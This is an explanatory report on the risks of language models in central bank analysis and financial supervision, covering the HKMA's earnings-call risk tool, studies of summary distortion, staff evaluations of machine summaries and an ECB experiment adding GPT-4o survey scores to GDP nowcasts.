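# Risks of language models in central bank analysis and financial supervision

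## What central banks and supervisors use language models for

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that read and write language in response to instructions. They became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and central banks and financial supervisors soon began trying them in their own work. Staff use or test them to summarise what bank managers tell investors, estimate current economic growth, score the tone of policy statements and compare banks' documents with the rules. In this work, a model may miss a finding or invent one. It may do well in a test on past data only because its training text contained what happened next, and it may give a different assessment of the same facts when someone rewords the question. Institutions that rely on the same model can all make the same mistake at once, and when a decision goes wrong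 it may be unclear who is responsible.

A central bank manages a country's money. It sets a short-term interest rate, usually to keep inflation low. That rate affects the cost of loans and mortgages. A committee meets every few weeks to decide on the rate and publishes a statement explaining its choice. Traders read the statement word by word to judge the bank's policy stance, meaning how far it leans towards higher rates (hawkish) or lower ones (dovish). Before each meeting, staff brief the committee using statistics, business surveys and notes of conversations with firms. Official growth figures appear weeks after a quarter ends, so staff also produce a nowcast, which is an estimate for the current period.

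A financial supervisor is the public authority that checks whether banks and other financial firms are sound and follow the rules. In some countries this is the central bank, in others a separate agency. Part of a supervisor's work is doing calculations on the figures that firms report, such as their capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). Much of the rest is reading board minutes, auditors' reports and recovery plans (a bank's account of how it would restore its finances after severe losses), and following earnings calls, in which a listed company's managers present results and answer analysts' questions. Supervisors then write inspection reports, decisions and letters to the firm.

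### How a model produces an answer

The instructions and text that a user gives a model for one task make up the prompt. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

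Suppose a model is summarising a business survey and has written "Orders in the third quarter". The next word can be either "rose", with a score of 2, or "fell", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "rose" with probability 0.73. At 0.5 the probability is 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero. At a temperature of 1, about one in four runs (complete executions of the prompt) would therefore report that orders fell. The rest of the summary would then build on that word, because the model continues from the text it has already written.

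Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation. Some remains because providers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how numbers are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Providers also replace their models from time to time, which can change the answers. Ten identical runs at zero temperature are weak evidence that an answer is right, because the model may be repeating the same mistake. Recent models write out their working at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate on many tasks, but they produce that working in the same way, token by token.

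That procedure does not compare the output with a source. A model learns which continuations are plausible, and a plausible sentence about a bank's capital ratio may contain a figure that appears nowhere in the bank's accounts. When a language model makes a statement that its sources do not support, the statement is called a hallucination. In supervisory work, it could be a wrong figure, a paragraph of regulation that does not exist, or a remark that a chief executive never made. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can look up a suspicious figure in a minute but has to read the whole document to find out what a summary left out, and so loses the time the summary was meant to save.

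A general model is also limited by its training text, which will not include a supervisor's internal guidance and may include an outdated version of a rule. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies relevant documents when someone asks a question. The institution first splits its documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. This process does not change the model itself, although supervisors sometimes describe such a tool as "trained" on their rulebook.

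*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reviews supervisors' use of generative AI, the class of systems, including LLMs, that produce text, images or other content. It reports that several authorities were building tools of this kind. One was a chatbot that answers questions about regulations and cites the document behind each answer. A citation shows where the answer is supposed to come from, but the supervisor still has to open the document to see whether the answer follows, so the paper goes too far in saying that this chatbot eliminates the "black-box" problem of other chatbots. The search can also retrieve a rule but miss an exception that appears many pages later. A second authority was evaluating a variant called Graph RAG, which adds a map of how the pieces of regulation relate to one another and could help the search find such exceptions. That authority was still comparing the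 computing cost of Graph RAG with that of the standard method.

### The main uses

*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of how central banks themselves use AI. It covers a survey of the members of the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Economic modelling and sentiment analysis made up 32% of the reported uses, while information search and text generation, including chatbots, made up 30% and operations on data 22%. These shares include pilots as well as finished tools, and older machine learning as well as LLMs.

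In economic analysis, economists typically use LLMs to turn text into numbers. For example, they have extracted measures from the discussions of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The model gives each document a score, and economists can then plot the scores over time or relate them to inflation. Each score depends on a judgment that a different prompt might have changed, even though the scores look as objective as any other data series. Economists also use LLMs for more routine tasks, such as writing and explaining code, summarising literature and editing drafts.

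Language models can also help with nowcasting, which means estimating current economic growth. Business surveys appear before the official figures and often include managers' comments or a written commentary alongside the numerical results. A model can read this text and return either an estimate of growth or a score that an ordinary forecasting equation uses as an additional input. The method is hard to test on past quarters because a model whose training text describes those quarters may already have learned how they turned out.

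Central bank statisticians use AI to process and check data. The tasks that central banks reported to Araujo and colleagues include finding outliers (values so far from the rest that they may be reporting errors) and generating synthetic data (artificial records that resemble confidential ones closely enough for researchers to work with). LLMs can also turn free text into tables. An error in this work can spread to many forecasts and models, because people rely on official statistics without seeing how they were compiled.

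Prenio sorts most supervisory applications into basic document processing, knowledge management and document review. Basic document processing means drafting and editing inspection reports, decisions and letters, or summarising and translating news and firms' submissions. In early 2025 supervisors did much of this with publicly available products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Knowledge management covers the regulatory chatbots described above. One authority was also building a chatbot on past rulings in disputes between financial firms and their customers, so that staff could treat similar cases alike.

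In document review, the software also makes a first assessment of the supervised firm. Prenio describes a tool that reads external auditors' reports on payment companies, which arrive as scanned pages, slides or tables with no common format. It extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades how far each company complies. Supervisors use the result to decide which companies to examine next and which to consider for enforcement action. Another authority was developing a tool for board minutes that would estimate how much each director dominates the discussion, how diverse the opinions are and how much reputational risk the bank runs. A third was building one for recovery plans. It looks for required elements, classifies them, gives reasons and marks what needs a closer look. A supervisor then makes the final evaluation.

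Small error rates add up over many checks. If a tool checks a recovery plan for 50 elements and is right 98% of the time on each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A supervisor who rereads the plan will probably catch the mistake, but one who looks only at the elements the tool has marked will catch it only if it is visible there.

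### Tools in use, pilots and research papers

News that a central bank "uses AI" can refer to a deployed tool, a pilot or a research paper. Staff rely on a deployed tool in their ordinary work. A pilot is a trial with real documents or real users, and the institution may well abandon it. A research paper reports an experiment by central bank economists, often on past data, and usually states that the views are the authors' own. A good result in such a paper is evidence about the method but does not show that the bank has adopted it.

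The supervisory tools with the most influence over a judgment were also the least finished. Most of the applications in use in early 2025 did basic document processing. Those in development were spread over all three of Prenio's categories, and experiments clustered in knowledge management and document review.

Most authorities that had deployed a tool let each supervisor choose whether to use it, and only one had a generative AI application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. Some authorities expected generative AI to give them more accurate information, yet inaccuracy was one of the two obstacles they cited most often, along with getting staff to accept the tools. Prenio suggests that the mostly optional use of these tools explains the apparent contradiction. An optional reference tool can be wrong now and then without much harm, but the same error rate would be more serious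 in a compulsory step.

Central banks that invest their countries' reserves set similar limits on AI. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), from a think tank that convened a working group of such institutions, reports that they use AI to speed up workflows but keep it out of decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. The institutions with the most advanced use were also the most concerned about the risks. Experience may have shown them faults that newcomers have not yet seen, or cautious institutions may test more thoroughly, but a group of ten central banks is too small to tell.

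### How many institutions use them

Besides the surveys by Araujo and colleagues and by Prenio for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, a third survey compares authorities with the industry they oversee. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked both groups how far they had got with AI of any kind.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Main result |
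|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues | September–November 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | 88% use generative AI; about 25% have several AI applications in production |
| Prenio | January–March 2025 | 42 financial authorities | 32 experiment with, develop or use generative AI for supervision; 12 of them use it |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 central banks and regulators; 352 financial firms | 20% of authorities and 40% of firms at an advanced stage of AI adoption |

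The 88% and the 25% come from the same central banks but measure different levels of adoption. An institution counts towards the 88% if it uses generative AI tools at all, and towards the 25% only if it has put several AI applications into full production. Araujo and colleagues write at one point that a quarter of *use cases* reach full-scale implementation, but the note to their chart defines the figure as a share of respondents. The note's definition is the safer reading, and under it the 25% doesn't measure how many individual projects succeed.

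Firms lead authorities by about two to one in the Cambridge figures, partly because 203 of the 352 firms are fintechs, young technology-based companies that adopt AI faster than established banks and insurers. Among traditional institutions alone, 30% had reached an advanced stage, compared with 20% of authorities. The difference is wider for generative AI, which 75% of traditional institutions and 52% of authorities were at least piloting. Respondents graded themselves, and participation was voluntary, so enthusiasts may be over-represented on both sides. Only two of the authorities were from North America.

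Few of these authorities reported having fully deployed an AI tool for any particular task. Their most common use of AI was in market surveillance and the detection of misconduct, where 9% had fully deployed a tool and 22% were piloting one. For supervision and inspection processes, 5% had deployed a tool and 19% were piloting one. In advanced economies, 33% of authorities had reached an advanced stage, compared with 10% in emerging and developing economies. In a summary published by the Cambridge centre, World Bank staff reported that in mid-2025 employees of the authorities in emerging and developing economies widely used generative AI for drafting and summarising, but few authorities used AI for core supervisory tasks.

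The share of supervisory authorities using AI in their supervision has since risen to roughly three quarters of 35 institutions, from 24.2% a year earlier, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). Summarisation is the leading use. Each institution accounts for almost three percentage points, so a change in who answers could explain part of the increase, but hardly all of it. Economists at central banks report a milder shift. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), they rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. A Bank of Japan survey found that more than 90% of Japan's financial institutions were using generative AI by August 2026, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026), and most of them called the technology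 usable but in need of improvement in all areas.

The Irving Fisher Committee published another report on the subject, Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), on 28 October 2026. On the same day, CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI* (2026) reported, citing the BIS, that central banks expect AI to have its largest effect on cyber security and a much smaller one on monetary policy. Their expectations were similar in 2024, when cyber security, statistics and research ranked highest and respondents expected a milder effect on the core policy tasks.

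### Why a mistake here differs from one in a private firm

A central bank that misreads the outlook for inflation may set the wrong interest rate for everyone who borrows or saves in its currency, whereas an investment fund that makes the same mistake loses its clients' money. The central bank's published words alone can move bond prices and exchange rates within seconds. It also depends on its credibility, because its announcements have less effect on what people expect if the public doubts its statistics or its account of the economy. The stakes are highest in unusual times. Members of OMFIF's working group worried about reliability because AI tools often misinterpret unusual scenarios, and central banks exist to handle rare, disruptive shocks.

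Central banks and supervisors also hold confidential information, such as unpublished rate decisions, loan-level data and the minutes of bank boards. An employee who pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot discloses it to an outside company. Three quarters of the central banks in the 2024 survey restricted AI tools to protect confidentiality, and some allowed confidential material only on their own computers, often without an internet connection. The strongest models generally run on their makers' servers, so a supervisor limited to models it can run on its own computers may be using a weaker model than the banks it supervises.

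Supervisors also exercise public power. They can refuse a firm a licence, order it to raise capital or fine it, and the firm cannot take its business to another authority. The firm is entitled to reasons. As Prenio notes, supervisory opinions and actions need a clear and sound rationale. Saying that "the model graded the plan as deficient" does not provide one. Whatever the internal rules on responsibility, the official who signs the decision has to be able to defend it without the model.

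The last difference is that fewer people are in a position to catch a supervisor's mistakes. If an analyst at one investment bank relies on a faulty summary of an earnings call, analysts at other banks have heard the same call, and some will trade on a better reading. A supervisory file is often read by only one authority. The supervised firm will protest if a model invents a breach, and someone will check, but the firm has little reason to mention a real breach that the model missed, so the error can go unnoticed until the firm is in trouble. Errors in nowcasts are easier to catch because private forecasters publish rival estimates and the official figure arrives within weeks.

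## Summarising bank earnings calls: the Hong Kong Monetary Authority

An earnings call can reveal a problem months before it appears in the statistics. A bank reports a loan as delinquent only after the borrower has missed payments, whereas an analyst can ask about loans at risk as soon as interest rates rise. But no supervisor has the staff to read the calls of every listed bank in the world. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the city's central bank and supervises its banks, tried using a language model for the first reading. Its research memorandum *Utilising Generative AI Tools to Monitor Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (March 2025) covers more than 11,600 transcripts from 520 listed banks between 2019 and 2024. About 42% of the banks are in North America, 25% in the Asia-Pacific region and 21% in Europe.

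The memorandum is a research paper, but the HKMA has since moved closer to everyday use of the technology. It integrated generative AI tools into its supervisory processes in 2025, according to *Banking Stability*, a chapter of its annual report for that year. It also uses in-house tools to track earnings calls, news and social media so that it can monitor non-bank financial firms, which don't file regular reports with it, according to Risk.net's *Hong Kong watchdog taps GenAI to monitor shadow banking risk*.

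### From a transcript to a count of risks

The HKMA's in-house tool, SARA, runs on open models, whose weights anyone can download. For this study the staff used Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They chose it over more advanced closed models because outsiders know too little about the data used to train those models. Software first splits each transcript into passages of at most 2,000 tokens, since models tend to do worse on very long texts. It keeps each analyst's question together with the answer and deletes the speakers' names and job titles. The model then receives one passage at a time and is told to list at most seven negative factors about the company, or to write "Nil" if there are none. The temperature is low (0.05), so repeated runs should give nearly the same list.

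One of the HKMA's examples comes from the Bank of Queensland's results call of October 2022. The speaker said uncertainty remained because of inflation, rising interest rates, global tensions and slowdown, and supply and labour problems. A few sentences later, the speaker said rising rates should improve the bank's net interest margin (roughly, the difference between what it earns on loans and what it pays for funding), although higher funding costs would offset part of the gain. The model produced seven negative factors from this passage, including "Rising interest rates pose a risk."

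The second step assigns each sentence to topics. The HKMA drew up a list of 37, from deposit outflows to cyber security, and gave each one an anchor sentence to represent it. An embedding model, which the staff had trained further on more than 300 labelled sentences about banking risks, turns the summary sentence and the anchors into lists of numbers. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the sentence's list s and each anchor's list a:

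similarity(s, a) = (s · a) / (‖s‖ ‖a‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. For the short lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the similarity is (1×2 + 2×1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. A sentence counts towards a topic if it scores above 0.6, and towards three topics at most.

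Suppose "Rising interest rates pose a risk" scores 0.78 against the anchor for the interest rate environment, 0.63 against the anchor for monetary policy and funding costs, and less than 0.6 against the other 35. It counts towards both topics, which belong to the category of interest rate risk. But the anchor for the interest rate environment includes the words "Interest rate hikes will create losses in fixed income portfolio", and the speaker mentioned no such losses. Cosine similarity is good at detecting that two sentences concern the same subject but much weaker at detecting that they disagree about it, so the count of interest rate worries now includes a bank that expected a net gain from higher rates.

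About a quarter of the sentences match none of the 37 topics. In the third step, a program called BERTopic groups these sentences into clusters by similarity, and Llama 3 suggests a label for each cluster after reading 20 typical examples. The HKMA hopes to use these clusters to find risks missing from the list. The last step counts the mentions of each topic per half-year and divides by the number of transcripts, since some banks hold more calls than others. It also counts how often two topics come up together.

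Dividing by the transcript count corrects for the number of calls but not for their length. A longer call has more passages, and each passage can yield up to seven negative factors.

### Four episodes and one early warning

The HKMA checked the results against four periods of stress. In the first half of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the share of sentences that fitted no topic rose above its usual level. BERTopic sorted these sentences into more than 80 clusters. Of the five leading clusters, two concerned the pandemic and one concerned doubts about dividends, which several supervisors had restricted. Another consisted of the legal disclaimer about forward-looking statements that companies routinely attach to their calls. The method found the new risk, but someone had to separate it from this boilerplate.

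Mentions of political risk rose 3.7-fold in the first half of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and close to 85% of the European banks mentioned it. In the first half of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, joint mentions of interest rate risk and liquidity risk rose 2.6-fold. Banks with less capital also had more discussion of interest rates in their question-and-answer sessions. The HKMA excluded banks whose only calls took place before the turmoil began in March from that comparison, so the result describes what people said once the trouble was public, and the memorandum reports no warning from earlier calls.

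Commercial real estate is the case where the HKMA does claim an early warning. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made loans on offices and shops harder to refinance. Mentions of this risk in US banks' calls rose notably in the second half of that year, mostly in the question-and-answer sessions. The HKMA compared these mentions with the delinquency rate, the share of such loans on which borrowers have fallen behind, using second- and fourth-quarter figures for each year. The same series is available on FRED, the Federal Reserve's database, as *Delinquency Rate on Commercial Real Estate Loans (Excluding Farmland)*.

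| End of | Delinquency rate |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0.71% |
| December 2022 | 0.68% |
| June 2023 | 0.84% |
| December 2023 | 1.15% |
| June 2024 | 1.40% |
| December 2024 | 1.55% |

On these half-yearly figures, the warning came about six months before the first increase and a year before the rate passed 1%. The lead looks shorter on the quarterly figures, because the rate reached its low of 0.62% in the third quarter of 2022 and had begun to rise by December, in the same half-year that the mentions increased. However, the official figures take about two months to appear. A supervisor reading the calls in late 2022 would have had a useful head start of one or two quarters.

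The stress was also mild by historical standards. The rate was 1.50% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED, compared with 9.13% in early 2010. A rise in mentions can show that people are worried, but not how large the losses will be.

A second piece of evidence is that US banks whose calls mentioned commercial real estate more often in the second half of 2022 suffered larger falls in their share prices from 29 June 2022 to 30 June 2023. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The HKMA calls this period the following year, but it begins before the calls took place, so some prices may have fallen first and prompted the analysts' questions. The period also includes the bank failures of March 2023, and the HKMA cautions against attributing the falls to property alone.

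The memorandum's last exercise is the closest to a real forecast. From transcripts collected by 28 December 2024, the HKMA concluded that credit risk and political risk deserved closer monitoring, with trade tariffs a particular concern. Trade tensions did escalate in 2025, and the HKMA stepped up its surveillance of banks' liquidity and market risks. However, tariffs had been a prominent issue in the US presidential election, so a supervisor could have identified this risk without transcripts from 520 banks.

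### Counting the false alarms

The HKMA chose the four episodes knowing what had happened. With 37 topics and 11 changes from one half-year to the next, there are 407 movements that could match an episode. If only 5% of them were large by chance, there would be about 20 false alarms, and checking only the known crises would miss them. The HKMA found more risk sentences per transcript in the stressed periods than in calmer ones, which is encouraging. But it didn't define how large a rise counts as an alarm, so we don't know how often the tool would have raised one in a quiet half-year. It also didn't compare the results with a simple count of phrases such as "commercial real estate", which might have given the same warning without a language model.

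The test results may also overstate the model's performance because of look-ahead bias, in which a model uses information about later events that it learned in training. Llama 3's training data run to December 2023, although the authors found no mention of the pandemic in its output for 2019.

False alarms matter most when real problems are rare. Suppose that a supervisor applies a tool of this kind to 520 banks, 10 of which have a real new problem. The tool detects 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the sound banks. It then flags 9 banks correctly and about 26 by mistake (5% of 510), so only about one flag in four is right. In general, if p is the share of banks with a problem, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

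d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Detecting every bank with a problem would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 26% to 28%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 64%. If just 2 of the 520 banks had a problem, fewer than one flag in fifteen would be correct.

These rates are invented for illustration, because the HKMA published none. A tool with these rates would still be useful, since reading 35 calls is far less work than reading 520. But staff who have chased three false flags for every real one may start to skim the flagged calls, and the tenth troubled bank would be among the 485 or so that the tool did not flag. To measure the real rates, supervisors would have to read a random sample of transcripts in full, including those for which the model wrote "Nil", and list the risks themselves before looking at the model's output.

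### How a summary goes wrong

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, sorts the errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, including wrong figures, facts attributed to the wrong company, reversed negations and tentative statements presented as definite. The types do not include omitted risks, because the paper's definition covers only claims that the summary makes. A summary that leaves out a bank's worst problem could therefore be counted as error-free.

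The HKMA's limit of seven factors per passage means that the model must omit some problems when a passage describes more than seven, which is most likely to happen in a crisis. In the Bank of Queensland example, the model reached the limit partly by splitting one sentence of the source into four factors, and it would have had no room for an eighth factor, however serious.

The model also dropped qualifiers in the same example. The speaker said that higher rates would help the margin, but the model mentioned this only as "positive NIM momentum" that rising funding costs may offset. It also listed "cost headwinds" but left out the end of the speaker's sentence, which said that the bank was managing to "positive jaws", meaning income growing faster than costs. The model was following its prompt, which called only for negative factors. The resulting counts can therefore show that talk of a risk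 has increased, but not whether the good news in the same calls outweighed it.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two language models read transcripts of 297 earnings calls of large US companies from fiscal 2025 and judge whether each supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. The two models then judged the companies again from summaries about a twentieth as long. When GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote the summaries from a simple prompt, the judgment changed for 24.9% of the calls. Rereading the full transcript changed it for only 5.7%, so chance explains less than a quarter of the changes. The readers in this test were models, and a human analyst might have noticed that something was missing.

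More judgments changed for quarterly filings, at 31.5%. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Telling the model to preserve caveats reduced the changes to 21.2% for filings but only to 22.1% for calls. Better instructions would therefore help a supervisor more with written reports than with earnings calls.

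Models also turn limited findings into general ones. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the HKMA's model, overgeneralised in 69–73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. Asking for accuracy made the models overgeneralise slightly more. Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion by 76%, so the HKMA's setting of 0.05 probably helped. Part of the effect comes from changes of tense that would matter little in banking, but "Rising interest rates pose a risk", which specifies no bank, period or amount, is the kind of sentence that Peters and Chin-Yee had in mind.

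A language model used to find bad news may also invent it. The HKMA trained its topic classifier mainly on sentences that a language model had drawn from calls in 2016–2018. One of its published examples reports that a company had to strengthen its controls against money laundering, "which may indicate past weaknesses in this area". That reads like the model's inference rather than something a bank manager would tell investors. The HKMA labelled the sentence as a compliance risk, so the classifier learned to treat such guesses as findings. A strength of the design is that a supervisor can check each sentence against its source passage, but the charts show only totals.

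Translation can also introduce errors before the model summarises a call. Some banks, particularly in the Asia-Pacific region, hold their calls in other languages, and the HKMA used machine translations of these. It did not publish a separate test of the translations. If a translation drops a "not", the summary may accurately reflect the mistranslated text, and a supervisor who traces the sentence back will find only the faulty translation. Checking the translation requires someone who can read or listen to the original.

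Finally, the people on the call may know that software will analyse what they say. Computer programs downloaded US companies' annual and quarterly reports about 165 million times in 2016, up from 360,861 in 2003, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with many machine readers adapted by making their filings easier to process and using fewer words that algorithms count as negative. Much of the evidence comes from what happened after two researchers published a list of negative financial words in 2011. Companies with many machine readers began avoiding those words more than words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. An earlier working paper version (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also found that managers of such companies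 sounded more positive and excited to speech-analysis software.

These findings concern methods older than chatbots. A language model takes account of whole sentences, so swapping one word for another is less likely to mislead it. But the HKMA has published its prompt and named its model, Llama 3, which anyone can download. A bank's managers could run a draft speech through the model and reword the speech until the answer is "Nil". The HKMA acknowledges that speakers may adapt in this way and that its tool may then work less well. Analysts' questions are harder for a bank to script, which is a good reason to count them separately, as the HKMA did for commercial real estate.

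### Human and machine summaries compared

A natural safeguard is to have experienced staff read the summaries. An experiment at the Bank of Italy shows how much such readers' opinions differ. In *BankGPT*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B summarise five sections of the bank's April 2023 *Economic Bulletin*. In February 2024, 175 of about 600 staff in the bank's economics and statistics directorate compared these summaries with the official ones, two at a time, and rated their fluency, relevance and consistency with the facts. The researchers told them that every summary was machine-written, so that nobody would favour a text for having a human author.

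The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the paired comparisons into a ranking. It fits a strength π_i to each source i from the readers' answers. The probability that a reader prefers i to j is then π_i / (π_i + π_j). If the human text had a strength of 1.5 and a machine text a strength of 1, readers would choose the human text 60% of the time.

Overall, the staff showed no clear preference. They favoured the human summaries of the sections on the euro area and on banks, and the machine summaries of the sections on prices and financial markets, which contain more figures. Readers over 35, women, people with doctorates and past authors of the *Bulletin* were more likely to prefer the human text. Previous use of language models made no significant difference. Among the 110 people who had never written for the *Bulletin*, the human summaries ranked last.

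The experiment cannot show whether the authors' preference reflects knowledge of the subject or attachment to a house style that they helped to create. Preference is also a poor test of accuracy, because a reader choosing the more fluent paragraph could easily miss differences in substance. In the official summary of the euro area section, the available indicators "point to a slight expansion" in early 2023, whereas Llama 2's version states as fact that the economy "slightly improved in the first quarter". The two models' summaries also differ on who approved the European Union's plan to reduce its dependence on Russian energy. Llama 2's version has the European Commission approving it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's has the Council of the EU. The Commission had proposed the plan, and the Council adopted the legislation together with the European Parliament.

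Llama 2 70B did much worse in a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises the country's financial markets. The model was asked to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, focusing on references to ASIC. Reviewers who did not know AI was involved scored the human summaries about twice as high, according to the news site Riotact (2024). FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* quoted an ASIC official as saying that the AI summaries were not misleading but "just really didn't capture what the submissions were saying". ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

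The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast. Economists and editors had already organised each section of the Italian *Bulletin*, so the model only had to shorten it. The Australian submissions came from many authors with different purposes, and the model had to identify which remarks mattered to the regulator. Earnings calls are more like the submissions, because the remark a supervisor most needs may be one hesitant answer near the end of the question session.

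## Nowcasting growth from survey reports: the European Central Bank

A monthly business survey report is easier for a language model to read than an earnings call because it is two pages long, covers the same topics in the same order each month, and puts its main message at the top. De Bondt and Sun (2025), in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could find information in these reports that forecasters had missed. Both are economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Their paper is research and does not describe a tool that the bank relies on.

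### From 5,000 managers to one score

The reports accompany the purchasing managers' index (PMI), which the company S&P Global compiles from a survey of about 5,000 euro area firms. Each month, the managers who buy supplies for these firms say whether output has risen, fallen or stayed the same. S&P Global turns the answers into a diffusion index and adjusts it for seasonal patterns:

index = 1.0 × (% reporting a rise) + 0.5 × (% reporting no change) + 0 × (% reporting a fall)

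If 30% of managers report a rise, 50% no change and 20% a fall, the index is 30 + 25 + 0 = 55. Any value above 50 means more managers reported a rise than a fall. But the index measures how widespread an improvement is, not how large. It would also be 55 if 10% reported a rise and 90% no change, however large or small the rises were.

Managers can explain their answers in writing. The report quotes a few of these comments and adds S&P Global's own assessment, so the text may contain information missing from the index. De Bondt and Sun gave GPT-4o the first report for each month since January 2008. They told the model to answer as an economic expert, to score activity from −4 (significantly contracting) to +4 (significantly expanding), and to produce a table showing the release date, the month covered and the year.

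The researchers used the model's default settings, which produce different answers from run to run, and did not report how much the scores varied. They also tried other prompts, including one based on a question that ECB staff regularly put to companies. It defines activity more broadly than the original prompt and includes orders and deliveries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the diffusion index, compared with 0.85 for the original prompt (1 would mean the two moved exactly in step). The reports and the model were the same, so the difference came from the wording and from chance.

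Official GDP figures are quarterly, so de Bondt and Sun averaged each quarter's three monthly scores. For example, monthly scores of +2, +1 and 0 give a quarterly score of +1.

### Adding the score to an existing nowcast

The score does not produce a nowcast by itself. De Bondt and Sun added it to an existing one, using the regression

y_t = β·s_t + n_t + ε_t

Here y_t is GDP growth in quarter t, s_t is the score, n_t is the existing nowcast and ε_t is the remaining error. β is the value that minimizes the sum of squared errors. If the existing nowcast is 0.3%, the score is +2 and β is 0.05, the new nowcast is 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4%. If the score added no information to the existing nowcast, β would be close to zero.

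De Bondt and Sun used two benchmarks as the existing nowcast. One was the projections by staff of the ECB and the national central banks, which combine data with expert judgement. The other was the first GDP estimate from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which now appears about a month after the quarter ends. Improving on Eurostat's estimate means predicting how Eurostat will revise it, which is a different task from nowcasting. In a summary of their work, they note that these revisions can take up to three years. They measured both benchmarks against the latest GDP figures available when they wrote, for quarters from early 2008 to mid-2024.

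Over the whole sample, β was 0.08 for the staff projections, but the evidence that it differed from zero was weak. For Eurostat's first estimate it was 0.03, which could easily be chance. The results were clearer without four extreme quarters, one in 2009 and three in 2020. The diffusion index added nothing to the benchmarks, and its coefficient often had the wrong sign. De Bondt and Sun suggest that the text helps because it contains more information about services, for which official data arrive late.

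However, the staff finish their projections when only two of the quarter's three reports are out. The score in the main regression therefore includes a month of news that the staff did not have. When de Bondt and Sun used only the first two reports, the ordinary regressions no longer showed a significant improvement.

A regression also fits the data it was estimated on better than it will fit new data. For a stricter test, de Bondt and Sun estimated β on data up to the end of one year, used it for the next year's nowcasts, and repeated this for every year from 2016 to 2024. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE):

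RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (y_t − ŷ_t)² )

where ŷ_t is the nowcast and n is the number of quarters. Suppose that four nowcasts miss by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The average miss is 0.2, but the RMSE is 0.26, because squaring gives the large miss more weight. A gain of 20% would reduce the RMSE to 0.21. Since 0.8² = 0.64, the score would have to remove 36% of the benchmark's squared error.

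| Benchmark | Average gain from adding the score, without 2023–24 | Benchmark's RMSE, 2016–19 | Benchmark's RMSE, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff projections | 8–9% | 0.079 | 0.018 |
| Eurostat's first estimate | 17–18% | 0.048 | 0.006 |

The paper's abstract gives the average gain as about 20%, which is close to the result for Eurostat's estimate but more than twice the gain over the staff projections. The comparison with the staff projections matters more to a central bank that wants a better nowcast. Both averages leave out 2023 and 2024, when adding the score generally made the nowcasts worse. In the worst case, the error was 3.9 times the benchmark's. Over the full period from 2016 to 2024, the nowcasts with the score were significantly less accurate in three of the four comparisons.

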